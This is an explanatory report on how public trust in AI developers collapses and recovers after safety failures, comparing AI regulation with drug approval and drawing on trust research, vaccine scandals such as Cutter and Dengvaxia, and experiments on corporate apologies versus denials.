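# How trust in AI developers collapses and recovers after safety failures, judged by the history of drug scandals

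## What does it mean to trust an AI developer, and why compare it with a drug maker?

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build large AI models and sell access to them. Almost nobody who uses these models can examine them, so people rely on what the company tells them about safety. When a model causes harm or a safety claim proves false, they may trust the company less. The company may then apologise, reform itself, let in outside inspectors or simply wait. Researchers use the term "trust repair" both for these efforts to raise trust again and for any rise that results.

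AI developers have only a few years of failures behind them. Drug makers have had public safety scandals since at least the 1930s, and we can trace what happened afterwards to the companies, their sales and the law. Using that record to judge AI developers takes some care about what "trust" means and how far an AI model resembles a drug.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not the first can monitor or control the second. Trusting an AI developer therefore means being willing to depend on a company whose conduct one cannot check oneself. Trustworthiness is whether the company deserves that reliance, and a company can have either one without the other.

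In this model, trust rests on three judgements about the other party: its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular field, so a developer may be excellent at training models and poor at keeping them secure. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good for reasons other than profit. Integrity means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so a company that consistently puts profit above everything lacks it unless the truster accepts that principle. Serious doubt about any of the three can undermine trust. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which matters most when they know little about the company.

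Mayer and colleagues modelled trust between two specific parties in an organisation and deliberately left aside trust as a social phenomenon, so applying their model to the public and a company stretches it beyond its intended scope. The model also predicts trust from perceptions, such as how honest a company looks, whether or not the company is honest.

Evidence on consumers fits the model reasonably well. In *Consumer Trust*, Khamitov, Rajavi and colleagues pooled 549 studies from 1970 to 2020, with 324,834 respondents in 71 countries. Factors related to integrity, such as reputation and ethical conduct, had an average correlation with trust of 0.43 (0 would mean no link, 1 a perfect one). The average was 0.35 for factors related to reliability, such as quality and value for money, and only 0.21 for competence alone. These correlations do not establish what causes trust. Most of the purchases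 studied also carried little risk, so the averages are a loose guide to products that can kill. Perceived risk, for example, correlated negatively with trust (−0.36) where the physical risk was high, but only weakly where it was low.

### One incident, two kinds of failure

Suppose a developer sells hospitals an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to manage appointments. One weekend the agent cancels 4,000 real bookings, some of them cancer follow-ups, because it has wrongly classed them as duplicates.

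In one version of the story, the developer had tested the agent only on hospitals with a single patient numbering system because nobody thought to try it on a hospital with two. This is a competence failure, meaning harm that people attribute to a lack of skill or care. In another version, a tester had reported the same cancellations a month earlier, and an executive cut the finding from the published safety report to keep the launch date. This is an integrity failure, meaning harm that people attribute to dishonesty or to knowingly putting gain before safety. The second definition also covers some failures of benevolence, since an executive can put a launch date above patients without lying.

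The patients lose the same appointments whatever the cause. On Monday morning, outsiders know only that the bookings are gone, because the memo that reveals the cause is on the developer's own servers. The labels therefore describe what people believe about the cause, which can be wrong and can change overnight if the memo leaks. A company also has an incentive to present any failure as an honest mistake. Some cases are hard to classify even when all the documents are available. If the tester had asked for another week and a manager had refused, one reader would see carelessness and another greed.

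### Whose trust, and how to measure it

Different groups depend on a developer for different things, and they see different evidence.

| Audience | What it depends on the developer for | Where a loss of trust might show |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A product that works as promised | Cancelled contracts, less willingness to use the product |
| The public | Protection from systems that many of them never chose | Surveys, support for regulation |
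| Regulators | Complete and honest test results | Inspections, demands for raw data |
| Researchers | Published findings they can build on | Attempts to repeat the company's tests |
| Staff | Managers who act on warnings | Resignations, complaints taken outside the company |

These can diverge. The hospitals in the example might keep the agent because replacing it would take a year, while the tester resigns and the regulator asks for every test log since the launch. Khamitov and colleagues studied only individual consumers, so their averages aren't evidence about the regulator or the tester.

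Each way of measuring trust has a weakness. Surveys of stated trust are cheap and direct, but people do not always act on what they tell an interviewer. In the pooled studies, trust correlated with attitudes at 0.43 and with behaviour at 0.35. It correlated with satisfaction at 0.49 and with repeat buying at 0.26. Only 28 of the 1,164 results on the consequences of trust concerned a product's performance in the market. Willingness to use a product is closer to behaviour but is still a stated intention.

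Purchases are real behaviour, but they don't necessarily reflect trust. Mayer and colleagues pointed out that people cooperate with parties they distrust when they have no alternative, or when an outside power will punish betrayal. Steady sales after a scandal may show only that customers are stuck. Support for regulation is even harder to interpret. People may want a regulator because they distrust the developers or because they trust the government. Early polls found 52% and 70% support for approval of AI systems before release, but we can't tell from these results how much of that support came from each reason.

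The wording of the question also matters. When consumers judged a firm or brand, integrity counted for more than reliability (0.45 against 0.36), and the gap was wider for a whole industry (0.59 against 0.29). When they judged a technology, integrity counted for less than reliability (0.27 against 0.34), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. A scandal about dishonesty could therefore plausibly change the answers to "Do you trust AI?" and "Do you trust the company that made it?" by different amounts.

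### When more trust is a bad result

In the version of the hospital example with the suppressed memo, suppose the developer hires a good communications firm and its chief executive apologises on television. Six months later, surveys show that trust has returned to its earlier level, even though the executive who cut the finding still edits the safety reports.

This is worse than if trust had stayed low. The hospitals stop checking the agent's cancellations by hand, so the next fault goes unnoticed for longer. A rival that spent money on honest testing gains no customers for it. Legislators hear fewer complaints and turn to other issues. People are less watchful when they trust a company, which is useful if the company deserves it but dangerous otherwise. Mayer and colleagues mentioned the extreme case, "blind trust", in which people repeatedly trust where most others would agree they should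 not.

Distrust can also be misplaced, as when a patient comes to harm by refusing a good drug because its maker once lied about another. Trust should match trustworthiness, so an experiment that records only a rise in trust after an apology cannot show whether the rise was deserved. That would require evidence about the company's conduct, which is much harder to get.

### How a drug reaches the market

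In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell. A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people, which the agency has 30 days to review. There are three phases of human trials. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, the first usually involves 20 to 100 people and lasts several months, the second involves up to several hundred people and lasts up to two years, and the third involves 300 to 3,000 people and lasts one to four years. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, a third of those pass the second, and 25 to 30% of those pass the third, so six or seven in every hundred pass all three. The company then submits its evidence, and FDA reviewers decide whether to approve the drug for its intended use, according to the agency's *Step 4*. The FDA aims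 to finish in ten months, or six for a major advance. It long expected two large trials as a rule, but two senior officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), made one trial plus confirming evidence the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Post-market surveillance, the tracking of a drug's harms once it is on sale, follows approval. Companies, doctors and patients report problems, and the FDA can respond with new warnings or stronger measures.

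### What drugs and AI models have in common

Buyers cannot judge the safety of a drug or an AI system for themselves. A patient who has a heart attack a year after starting a drug cannot tell whether the drug caused it. A month-long trial of an AI agent gives a hospital little evidence about rare failures, even if the agent behaves normally throughout.

The maker holds most of the evidence. It designs the tests, runs them and, unless the law requires otherwise, chooses which results to publish. Approval rules changed this for drugs by requiring companies to provide evidence before they could sell them. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. It also contrasts drug companies, which cannot sell a drug without approval, with large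 technology firms, which can treat fines as a routine yearly expense.

Harm also tends to appear late. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that the data behind an approval often come from a few hundred or a few thousand people over a short period. If a drug kills one user in 10,000, there is roughly a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 people who take it in a trial will die from it. Among ten million users, it would kill about a thousand. AI models also have rare failures that appear only after release, because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, recommends monitoring their capabilities with a system patterned on post-market drug surveillance. It favours reports collected by a regulator, since the company running a model may have something to hide.

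### Where the comparison gives way

A drug is a fixed product, and its maker generally needs approval to change the formulation, labelling or dosage strength, according to the FDA's *Step 5*. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that AI models change through updates and retraining, and that the same model can perform differently in a new setting. A model's clean safety record may therefore belong to a version that the company no longer sells. The paper still finds the drug comparison useful as a rule of thumb.

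The FDA faces this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper on them in August 2026, and according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), it is considering a "competency-based approach" closer to how doctors are evaluated. Digital Health Insights reported that the FDA also asked the public what should happen when nobody can fully specify a tool's future modifications during testing.

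Drug trials also have defined endpoints, such as whether a blood-pressure drug lowers blood pressure in the patients it is meant for. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that testing it apart from its applications cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because the harm arises from the model and its setting together. This is a serious objection to any one-off safety test, but a weaker one to surveillance after release, which observes the product in use.

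An AI product can also harm people who don't use it. Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, and investigators can use prescriptions and insurance claims to count those people and compare them with everyone else. The patients whose appointments the agent cancelled had not bought it or agreed to its use. They appear on no list of users, and if they lose trust in the developer, its sales figures won't show it. We can therefore learn little about people like them from evidence about drug customers who switched brands after a scandal.

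Finally, an AI model can do damage before anyone sells it, unlike a drug sitting in a warehouse. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) notes that developers use models internally and test them on a small scale before wide release, and that models can be stolen, or leaked by insiders. It concludes that requiring a licence only for release may not be enough. Drug law has a partial counterpart to earlier licensing in the permission a company needs before its first human trial.

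### Should AI models need approval, as drugs do?

*Certified Safe* (2024), a policy report, opens with the more than 100 deaths from a 1937 medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. It describes in detail what approval regulation would involve for the most capable AI models. Under this kind of regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. The scheme borrows from the FDA, but more from how US authorities certify new aircraft.

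The scheme would cover any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. Before training starts, the developer applies for an authorisation, giving a timeline, estimates of what the model will be able to do and proof of agreed security measures. During training, the regulator draws up a list of requirements and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. The developer then runs the experiments on the finished model, and the regulator checks the results and issues a permit that sets the conditions of release. The regulator could recall the model later.

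*Certified Safe* gives several reasons to expect this to work. Few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator would have few applications to read. Developers already follow much the same stages. And approval would push companies to produce and share safety evidence that they now have little reason to release.

The report describes several problems with approval. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a technology with unfamiliar risks, and some requirements have no reliable experiments to test them. On the first point, the report cites Carpenter and Ezell's article *An FDA for AI?* (2024); Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist who has also written a history of the FDA. The computation threshold may become outdated. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but by late 2023 a model with 7 billion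 outperformed it. Compliance costs could slow development or shut out small firms. A developer might also falsify its test data or secretly use an unapproved model in-house. Approval therefore reduces the opportunities for integrity failures but doesn't eliminate them, since the regulator still depends on the applicant for much of its information.

Other critics object to the principle. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay from 2026, asks who defines "safe" and how long proving it takes, and counts the benefits people lose while they wait. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that officials could use such a power to punish companies they dislike. Delay is a real drawback of drug approval too, and the worry about political abuse is a reason to care how independent the regulator is.

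The phrase "FDA for AI" can cover arrangements very different from the FDA. In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett used the comparison for a planned executive order, which President Trump postponed shortly before he was due to sign it. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, compared the leaked draft with the real agency. The draft ruled out mandatory licensing and assigned the testing to the National Security Agency, which would have done it in secret. The FDA, by contrast, makes its rules after public comment and publishes its evaluations, and people can challenge its decisions in court. Secret tests might well make a model safer, but they would give a hospital deciding whether to buy it no evidence of that.

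## Why do some safety failures destroy trust while others barely reduce it?

The psychologist Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle holds that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it. The principle has held up fairly well as a general tendency, but it can't explain why two failures of similar size have such different effects. The difference depends partly on what people already believed about the company and whether it lied to them.

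### The asymmetry principle

Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that events that destroy trust tend to be specific and visible, like an accident or a lie, while good conduct, such as running a nuclear plant safely for a day, mostly goes unnoticed.

His evidence came from a survey about such a plant, described in Slovic (1998), *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*. Respondents rated how far each of 45 hypothetical news events, considered on its own, would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reported a new analysis of the answers. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad events averaged −4.73 and good ones +3.07.

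Individual events varied widely around those averages. Falsified records reduced trust the most, followed by employees drunk on the job. A cover-up and a lie to the government were also among the worst. A serious accident that the staff brought under control reduced it much less. Giving a local board the authority to close the plant raised trust the most.

The asymmetry also appears outside nuclear power and Western countries. Liang (*Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, 2026) gave 1,973 people in China either a news story about cooking oil or no story. Reading about a seller of fried dough sticks who changed his oil every day raised trust in people generally by 0.23 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers differ). Reading about a restaurant manager who broke the rules by reusing old oil lowered it by 0.43. This comparison assumes that changing the oil daily is as good as reusing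 it illegally is bad, which is very hard to establish. Most tests of the asymmetry have this problem.

Eiser and White also separated single events from policies, which cover many occasions. In Slovic's data, good policies raised trust more than good events did (3.64 against 2.50). In a small follow-up, again about nuclear power, good policies raised trust by almost the same amount as bad policies lowered it (1.69 and 1.68 on a scale from −3 to +3), but bad events still had nearly twice the effect of good ones. A company should therefore expect to gain less trust from publicising a single good deed than from making a lasting change in its rules.

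### What people already believe

Many of Slovic's respondents may have already disliked nuclear power, so bad news could have counted for more because it confirmed what they thought. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, examined this with 396 people in Britain, where opinion leaned against genetically modified food. Bad news again had the larger effect overall, but people with firm views for or against the food interpreted events in line with those views. Bad news also affected people in the middle more than good news did, even though they had no strong view to confirm. So bad news seems to carry more weight in itself, and prior beliefs also shape its effect.

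Existing distrust is also hard to reduce with good news. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear and food industries. People who distrusted an industry at the start trusted it less than others did after hearing news about it, whether the news was good or bad.

Eiser and White described an experiment in which participants read about the same six good and six bad events, set in either the nuclear industry or the drug industry, which they viewed less negatively. Bad news outweighed good for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for drug companies. That result reflects how those participants saw drug companies in the early 2000s, so it may not hold for an industry that has since lost goodwill.

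In all these studies, people reacted to events that researchers had invented or selected. Evidence from real events also suggests that trust can be sturdier than the asymmetry principle implies. Eiser had surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and he and his colleagues questioned the same people again afterwards. Opinion had shifted only modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* used the Eurobarometer surveys to follow British trust in the people who manage biotechnology. That trust fell between 1996 and 1999, after a run of bad publicity, then rose sharply by 2002, although it should have risen slowly according to the asymmetry principle.

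By this reasoning, an AI developer's first well-known failure will matter most to people who have not made up their minds about the company, because committed critics and enthusiasts will mostly interpret it to fit what they already think.

### Losing money and being lied to

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) compared the same bad behaviour with and without a lie. Its 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a money game with a partner they never met. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers measured trust by whether participants passed the money, and this measure closely matched how much participants said they trusted the partner.

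The researchers invented the partner and fixed its moves in advance. It returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2, then $9 in every later round. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also received a handwritten note promising them $12. The two groups therefore saw the same returns and differed only in whether they had been lied to.

Participants who had read no lie largely recovered their trust, even if they received no further messages. The researchers' statistical model implies that about 89% of them would pass the money in the long run, compared with about 52% of those who had read the lies. The gap between the two groups was already 36 percentage points by round 6.

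Some participants also received a promise before round 3 that the partner would return $9 every time. When the partner had not lied earlier, this promise raised passing in that round by 58 points. By round 6 the difference was only 7 points and no longer statistically significant, presumably because the partner's conduct had also persuaded participants who received no promise. When the partner had lied earlier, the same promise raised passing in round 3 by only about 7 points. An apology alone made no significant difference in either group.

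*Promises and lies* concludes that trust never fully recovers after deception, which is a strong claim to base on a few rounds of trustworthy behavior and a model's projection of later rounds. The lies also raised the share of participants who handed over money in round 2 by 35 percentage points, so deceived participants were more likely to have handed over money and got nothing back. Some of the lasting damage may come from that loss rather than the deception itself, although participants who trusted early also tended to recover faster.

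The game also made recovery easier than it would be for most companies, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money. A hospital that has cancelled its contract with an AI developer gets no such evidence. Schweitzer and colleagues expected trust to recover less in settings like this.

Concealment does similar damage even when nobody has made a promise. In one of Eiser and White's studies of nuclear managers, trust fell heavily only when the managers missed a danger and then hid it. Whether they had judged a danger correctly made no significant difference to trust on average, partly because people forgave false alarms.

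### Who gets the blame

Outside experiments, people usually hear about a harm before they work out who was responsible. In a product recall, they tend to hold the manufacturer more responsible if the fault arose in its own factory, or if it knew of the danger, than if a supplier sent it a bad part.

Blame for a dangerous drug is harder to assign, because a regulator approved it and a doctor prescribed it. Companies withdrew six major drugs between 2000 and 2006, including the painkiller Vioxx. In *Pharmaceutical product withdrawal*, Bunniran, McCaffrey and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned people to imagine one of four scenarios at different distances from a similar withdrawal, such as taking the withdrawn drug or taking a substitute for it. The closer people were to the withdrawal in their scenario, the more they blamed the company, the FDA and the doctor.

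Trust, by contrast, did not clearly differ between scenarios. Participants gave drug companies and insurers low scores and doctors and pharmacists higher ones. Bunniran and colleagues suggest that trust may survive one bad experience if people have had many good ones. That seems more convincing for doctors than for drug companies, whose scores may already have been too low to fall much. Participants also only imagined the withdrawal, so they lost nothing from it. Even so, the study is a reason not to treat anger at a company as proof that people have stopped trusting it.

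### How far distrust spreads

Researchers call it spillover when one company's failure reduces trust in other companies or products. Spillover seems to depend on how similar people think the products are. In the withdrawal experiment, people who imagined taking a drug of the same class as the withdrawn one assigned as much blame as those who imagined taking the withdrawn drug. Spillover did not seem to extend to a different kind of drug for the same disease.

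Distrust can also spread from one person to a whole group. Eiser and White found that when a doctor wrongly judged a situation safe, trust in doctors in general also fell, though by less than trust in that doctor. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies with nearly 12,000 people, in which having their trust kept or broken once changed how readily participants trusted someone else. The readers in Liang's experiment trusted society less because of one restaurant manager.

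These experiments are only indirect evidence about rival companies. The drug result is the most useful for AI because buyers might see the products involved as interchangeable. If customers think two developers build similar models, a failure at one will probably reduce trust in the other, even if the other tests its models far more carefully.

### The polio vaccine of 1955

In April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, on the same day that researchers announced it had succeeded in a huge trial. Manufacturers made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde, but one of them, Cutter Laboratories in California, left live virus in some batches. Within two weeks doctors were reporting paralysis in newly vaccinated children, often beginning in the injected limb. Cutter's vaccine killed ten people and paralysed about 200, including relatives and neighbours who caught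 the virus from vaccinated children.

On 27 April, within days of the first reports, health officials asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company did so. Investigators compared cases by manufacturer and found that they clustered around Cutter's product. In early May the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, suspended the whole programme so that inspectors could check the other manufacturers. Vaccination resumed in stages later that month, and the government tightened its safety tests.

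The incident had political consequences, including congressional hearings, but the debate was mainly about how the government should supply and supervise the vaccine. A California jury later held Cutter liable for the harm but decided it had not been negligent, so the jury did not find even a competence failure in this report's terms.

Some parents put off vaccinating their children that summer, but most eventually did it. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957, which could hardly have happened if many parents had refused the vaccine. They may have accepted it despite having little trust in the manufacturers, because polio terrified them and there was no other vaccine.

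### The dengue vaccine of 2016

In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first vaccine against dengue, a viral disease that mosquitoes spread. *Dengvaxia controversy* (Fatima and Syed, 2018) reports that the campaign involved more than 800,000 children. In November 2017 the French manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had not been infected before.

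Most of the vaccinated children were probably not in that group. *Misguided approach to dengue vaccine risk*, a letter on the controversy, cites an estimate that as many as 85% of people in such an area had already had dengue, and argues that the vast majority of the vaccinated children would benefit. But parents feared that their own child, already vaccinated, was among those who had not had dengue.

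Most countries responded to Sanofi's announcement by updating guidelines and labels, according to VOA's *Public Trust in Vaccines Plummets After Philippines Dengue Crisis*. But the Philippines suspended vaccination, and politicians used the affair against the previous government, which had introduced the vaccine. According to a timeline from TechNet-21 (2021), an immunisation network, on 10 January 2018 the Public Attorney's Office, a state legal aid body, autopsied five vaccinated children who had died. The next day, some parents in Zamboanga, in the south, refused to let their children take part in a deworming programme. On 2 February, a panel of medical experts reported no direct link between the deaths and the vaccine. The Public Attorney's Office also sued former health officials, accusing them of acting in "undue haste".

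Heidi Larson, Kenneth Hartigan-Go and Alexandre de Figueiredo measured the effect on trust in a study publicised by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. They surveyed 1,500 people in 2018 and compared the answers with a 2015 survey. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important had fallen from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe had fallen from 82% to 21%. Hartigan-Go was one of the former officials facing the lawsuit, but that is no particular reason to doubt the survey.

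Many people who stopped answering "strongly agree" seem to have moved only to a weaker answer. *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear* quotes a broader measure, in which support fell from nearly 100% in 2015 to between 60% and 80% in 2018. That is still a large loss, but far smaller than two-thirds of the country turning against vaccines.

The loss of trust spread beyond dengue vaccines. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed* links the scare to falling vaccination rates and outbreaks of measles and polio. Some research sites struggled to recruit people for trials of influenza and polio vaccines, according to Asian Scientist. In *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit*, one speaker also blamed Dengvaxia for lower uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines, Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam. That claim is harder to assess because people had many other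 reasons to hesitate over a COVID-19 vaccine.

Trust in vaccines began to recover in the Philippines in early 2018. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) found substantial gains from then on in the belief that vaccines are important, and smaller gains for safety and effectiveness. At the end of 2019, strong agreement on each question was still an estimated 23 percentage points or so below its 2015 level, but the uncertainty was large, with a range of 6 to 40 points for safety. The country had ranked in the world's top ten on all three questions in 2015, but ranked no higher than 70th in 2019.

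Even people who believed in vaccines could be reluctant to use them. *Factors affecting vaccine hesitancy among families with children* (Migriño, Gayados and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 110 people, mostly mothers, in two Manila neighbourhoods. Although 95.5% believed that vaccines protect, 36.4% were hesitant about vaccination. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* says confidence was apparently rebounding by 2020, when the pandemic brought a long lockdown and a strict vaccine mandate. This makes it hard to tell how far trust would have recovered by itself.

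### Why did the polio vaccine recover faster?

| | Cutter, 1955 | Dengvaxia, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced the problem | Health officials | The manufacturer |
| What went wrong | One company left live virus in some batches | The vaccine itself could raise the risk for some children |
| When authorities acted | About two weeks after the launch | About a year and a half after the launch, once Sanofi had announced the risk |
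| Politics | Hearings on supply and supervision | Attacks on the previous government, lawsuits against former officials |
| Later evidence | Polio cases fell by about 80% in two years | Surveys found a partial recovery by the end of 2019 |

American officials acted quickly after the polio vaccine failure, and they also gave parents a specific explanation, one company's bad batches, and a remedy that matched it. Philippine officials could stop using Dengvaxia, but this did nothing for children who had already received it. Having a specific cause and a matching remedy is a plausible reason the polio vaccine survived, and it fits the experiments on blame.

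Two cases can't establish this, however, because too much else differed. Fear of polio gave American parents a strong reason to return to vaccination whatever they thought of the authorities, and trust in government was unusually high at the time. The evidence also differs. For Cutter it is mainly what parents did, and for Dengvaxia it is mainly what people told interviewers. If a survey had asked Americans in June 1955 whether they strongly agreed that vaccines are safe, the results might have been as bad as the Philippine ones.

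A better comparison might be between the Philippines and the other countries that had approved Dengvaxia, 19 in all by Fatima and Syed's count. They received the same news from the same company at the same time, and most only changed the vaccine's label, so the announcement alone can't explain the collapse of trust in the Philippines. The political fight is an obvious possible cause, but the Philippines had also given the vaccine to hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren, whose parents had far more reason to be frightened than people in a country where few had taken it.

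## When does an apology restore trust?

A company that apologizes admits it did something wrong, which should lower trust, and suggests it will do better, which should raise it. Psychologists have mostly tested which effect is stronger by comparing apologies with denials. Much of this work builds on two experiments in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines an apology as a statement that accepts responsibility and expresses regret, and a denial as a statement that the accusation is false.

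### The job applicant and the tax return

In the first experiment, 200 students, most of them in graduate business courses, imagined they were hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed job interview played by actors. The recruiter, who had no proof, told the applicant that people at her previous firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard her accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough (a competence failure), and others heard her accused of understating the income on purpose (an integrity failure).

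The applicant then either apologised, accepting responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed it on office politics. The rest of the film was the same for everyone. Students rated her on several scales from 1 to 7.

The accusation alone did a lot of damage. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the average likelihood of hiring her fell from 5.28 to 3.26 if the accusation was ignorance, and from 4.84 to 2.00 if it was dishonesty. The main experiment measured how she stood after responding:

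| Accusation | Response | Perceived integrity | Likelihood of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Ignorance | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

Apologizing worked better when the job candidate was accused of ignorance, and denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. Neither response restored the likelihood of hiring her to its level in the pilot, before the accusation. In the first experiment, the pattern also did not appear on the scale measuring how far students would put themselves at risk by relying on her, which is the closest scale to trust in the sense of being willing to depend on someone. It did appear on that scale in the second, larger experiment.

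### Why an admission of dishonesty costs more

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how people judge skill and honesty. A batter who hits one home run has shown he can do it, and a later strikeout doesn't change that, because skilled people also have bad days. But a single theft marks someone as a thief. Years of honest work afterwards prove little, because dishonest people also behave well when someone is watching or there is nothing to gain.

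An apology is more likely to restore trust when the fault was ignorance than when it was cheating. People readily forgive ignorance and can believe a promise to improve. Someone who apologizes for cheating confirms that they were dishonest, which gives people little reason to believe the same promise, because a dishonest person would make it too.

The results only partly fit the explanation that an apology restores trust by promising improvement. Such a promise should have made the applicant seem more capable, but students rated her competence almost the same after she apologised for her ignorance as after a denial (4.56 against 4.46). They did rate her integrity higher after the apology, and perceived integrity also accounted for the effect of her response on hiring. Apologising for a mistake may work largely because admitting it looks honest.

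The tax return was equally wrong in every version, so the best response depended on how other people had described the cause. This gives companies even more reason to present any failure as an honest mistake.

### When the truth comes out

In the second experiment, 444 students watched the same interviews and then read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. Their average likelihood of hiring her was:

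| Accusation and ruling | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Ignorance, innocent | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty, innocent | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Once students knew the accused woman was guilty, they trusted her more if she had apologised, even for dishonesty. If they learned she was innocent of dishonesty, they trusted her much less if she had apologised, presumably because it made no sense to confess to something she had not done.

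Perceived integrity followed a different pattern. An applicant guilty of dishonesty scored 2.63 if she had apologised and 2.72 if she had falsely denied it, so lying did not lower her score. The score was already so low that it had little room to fall. Kim and colleagues worried that people punish false denials too lightly to discourage them, but the hiring scores are a clear exception.

### Do people judge companies the same way?

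Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, ran a similar test with a company. They gave 282 students at Lund University in Sweden two newspaper articles about Renergi, a fictitious Swedish energy firm whose executives were suspected of bribing foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version of the first article, investigators were still at work and the officials denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden camera had filmed an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. The second article, dated two days later, reported either that Renergi had admitted the bribery and apologised, or that it had dismissed the accusations as "groundless".

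The apology did no better when the evidence was strong, contrary to what the researchers expected. When the evidence was weak, perceived integrity averaged 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the denial and 2.44 after the apology. When there was film of the bribe, the averages were 3.16 and 2.43. The film did reduce denial's advantage in students' willingness to depend on the company, from 0.72 points to a statistically insignificant 0.15.

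Fuoli and colleagues suggest several reasons for the surprising result. Students rated the strong evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, so many still had doubts. The denial was confident and contained no arguments that they could challenge. Swedes also have unusually high trust in their courts, and may have assumed that a guilty company would not dare to lie.

The denial did better partly because it left students less well informed. Students who read the apology knew that Renergi had paid bribes, while those who read the denial could only guess, and it is reasonable to trust a company less after learning that it is corrupt. Even so, all four groups rated Renergi's integrity below the midpoint of the scale. No group read the accusations without a response, so we can't tell whether either response raised trust.

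Investors seem to judge apologies even more harshly. *Investor reactions to apologies for financial misconduct* (Ohlrogge, Hardies and Claeys, 2023) reports three experiments in which investors were less willing, or at best no more willing, to invest in a company that apologised for misconduct than in one that denied it. Apologies did no better than denials even when later evidence confirmed the allegations. This was partly because an apology made investors expect lawsuits. An investor can believe a company is being honest and still expect it to lose in court, so these results don't measure trust alone.

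Other research is more favorable to apologies. *Repairing Trust in Public Sector Agencies*, a review by Gillespie and Daly, describes an experiment in which Brühl, Basel and Kury (2018) tested 368 people's reactions to a company's integrity failure. The apology raised trust by making the company seem more credible, but also lowered it by making the company seem more responsible for the failure. Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2024) state their conclusion in their title, *Corporate apologies are effective because reform signals are weighted more heavily than culpability signals*. If that holds for integrity failures too, it contradicts the explanation Kim and colleagues gave for them. Gillespie and Daly also cite a 2020 study by Henderson, Welsh and O'Leary-Kelly, in which denial was the only one of several responses that failed to repair trust.

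### Why the results disagree

The studies probably disagree largely because researchers chose different kinds of failure. In earlier experiments on companies, apology usually worked better than denial, but Fuoli and colleagues point out that most of these experiments involved accidents, such as a plane crash or a faulty product. People tend to see accidents as failures of competence, and Kim and colleagues also found that apology works better than denial after such failures. An obvious accident, such as a plane crash, is also hard to deny.

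Some experiments tested more than an apology. In a 1995 study by Bradford and Garrett, about a drug that had made patients ill, the company's apology came with an offer to pay the patients' medical bills and an explanation that it had believed hospitals knew to test patients' blood before giving the drug. The denial used for comparison was much shorter and less sympathetic. People who preferred the apology may have been reacting to the money or the explanation.

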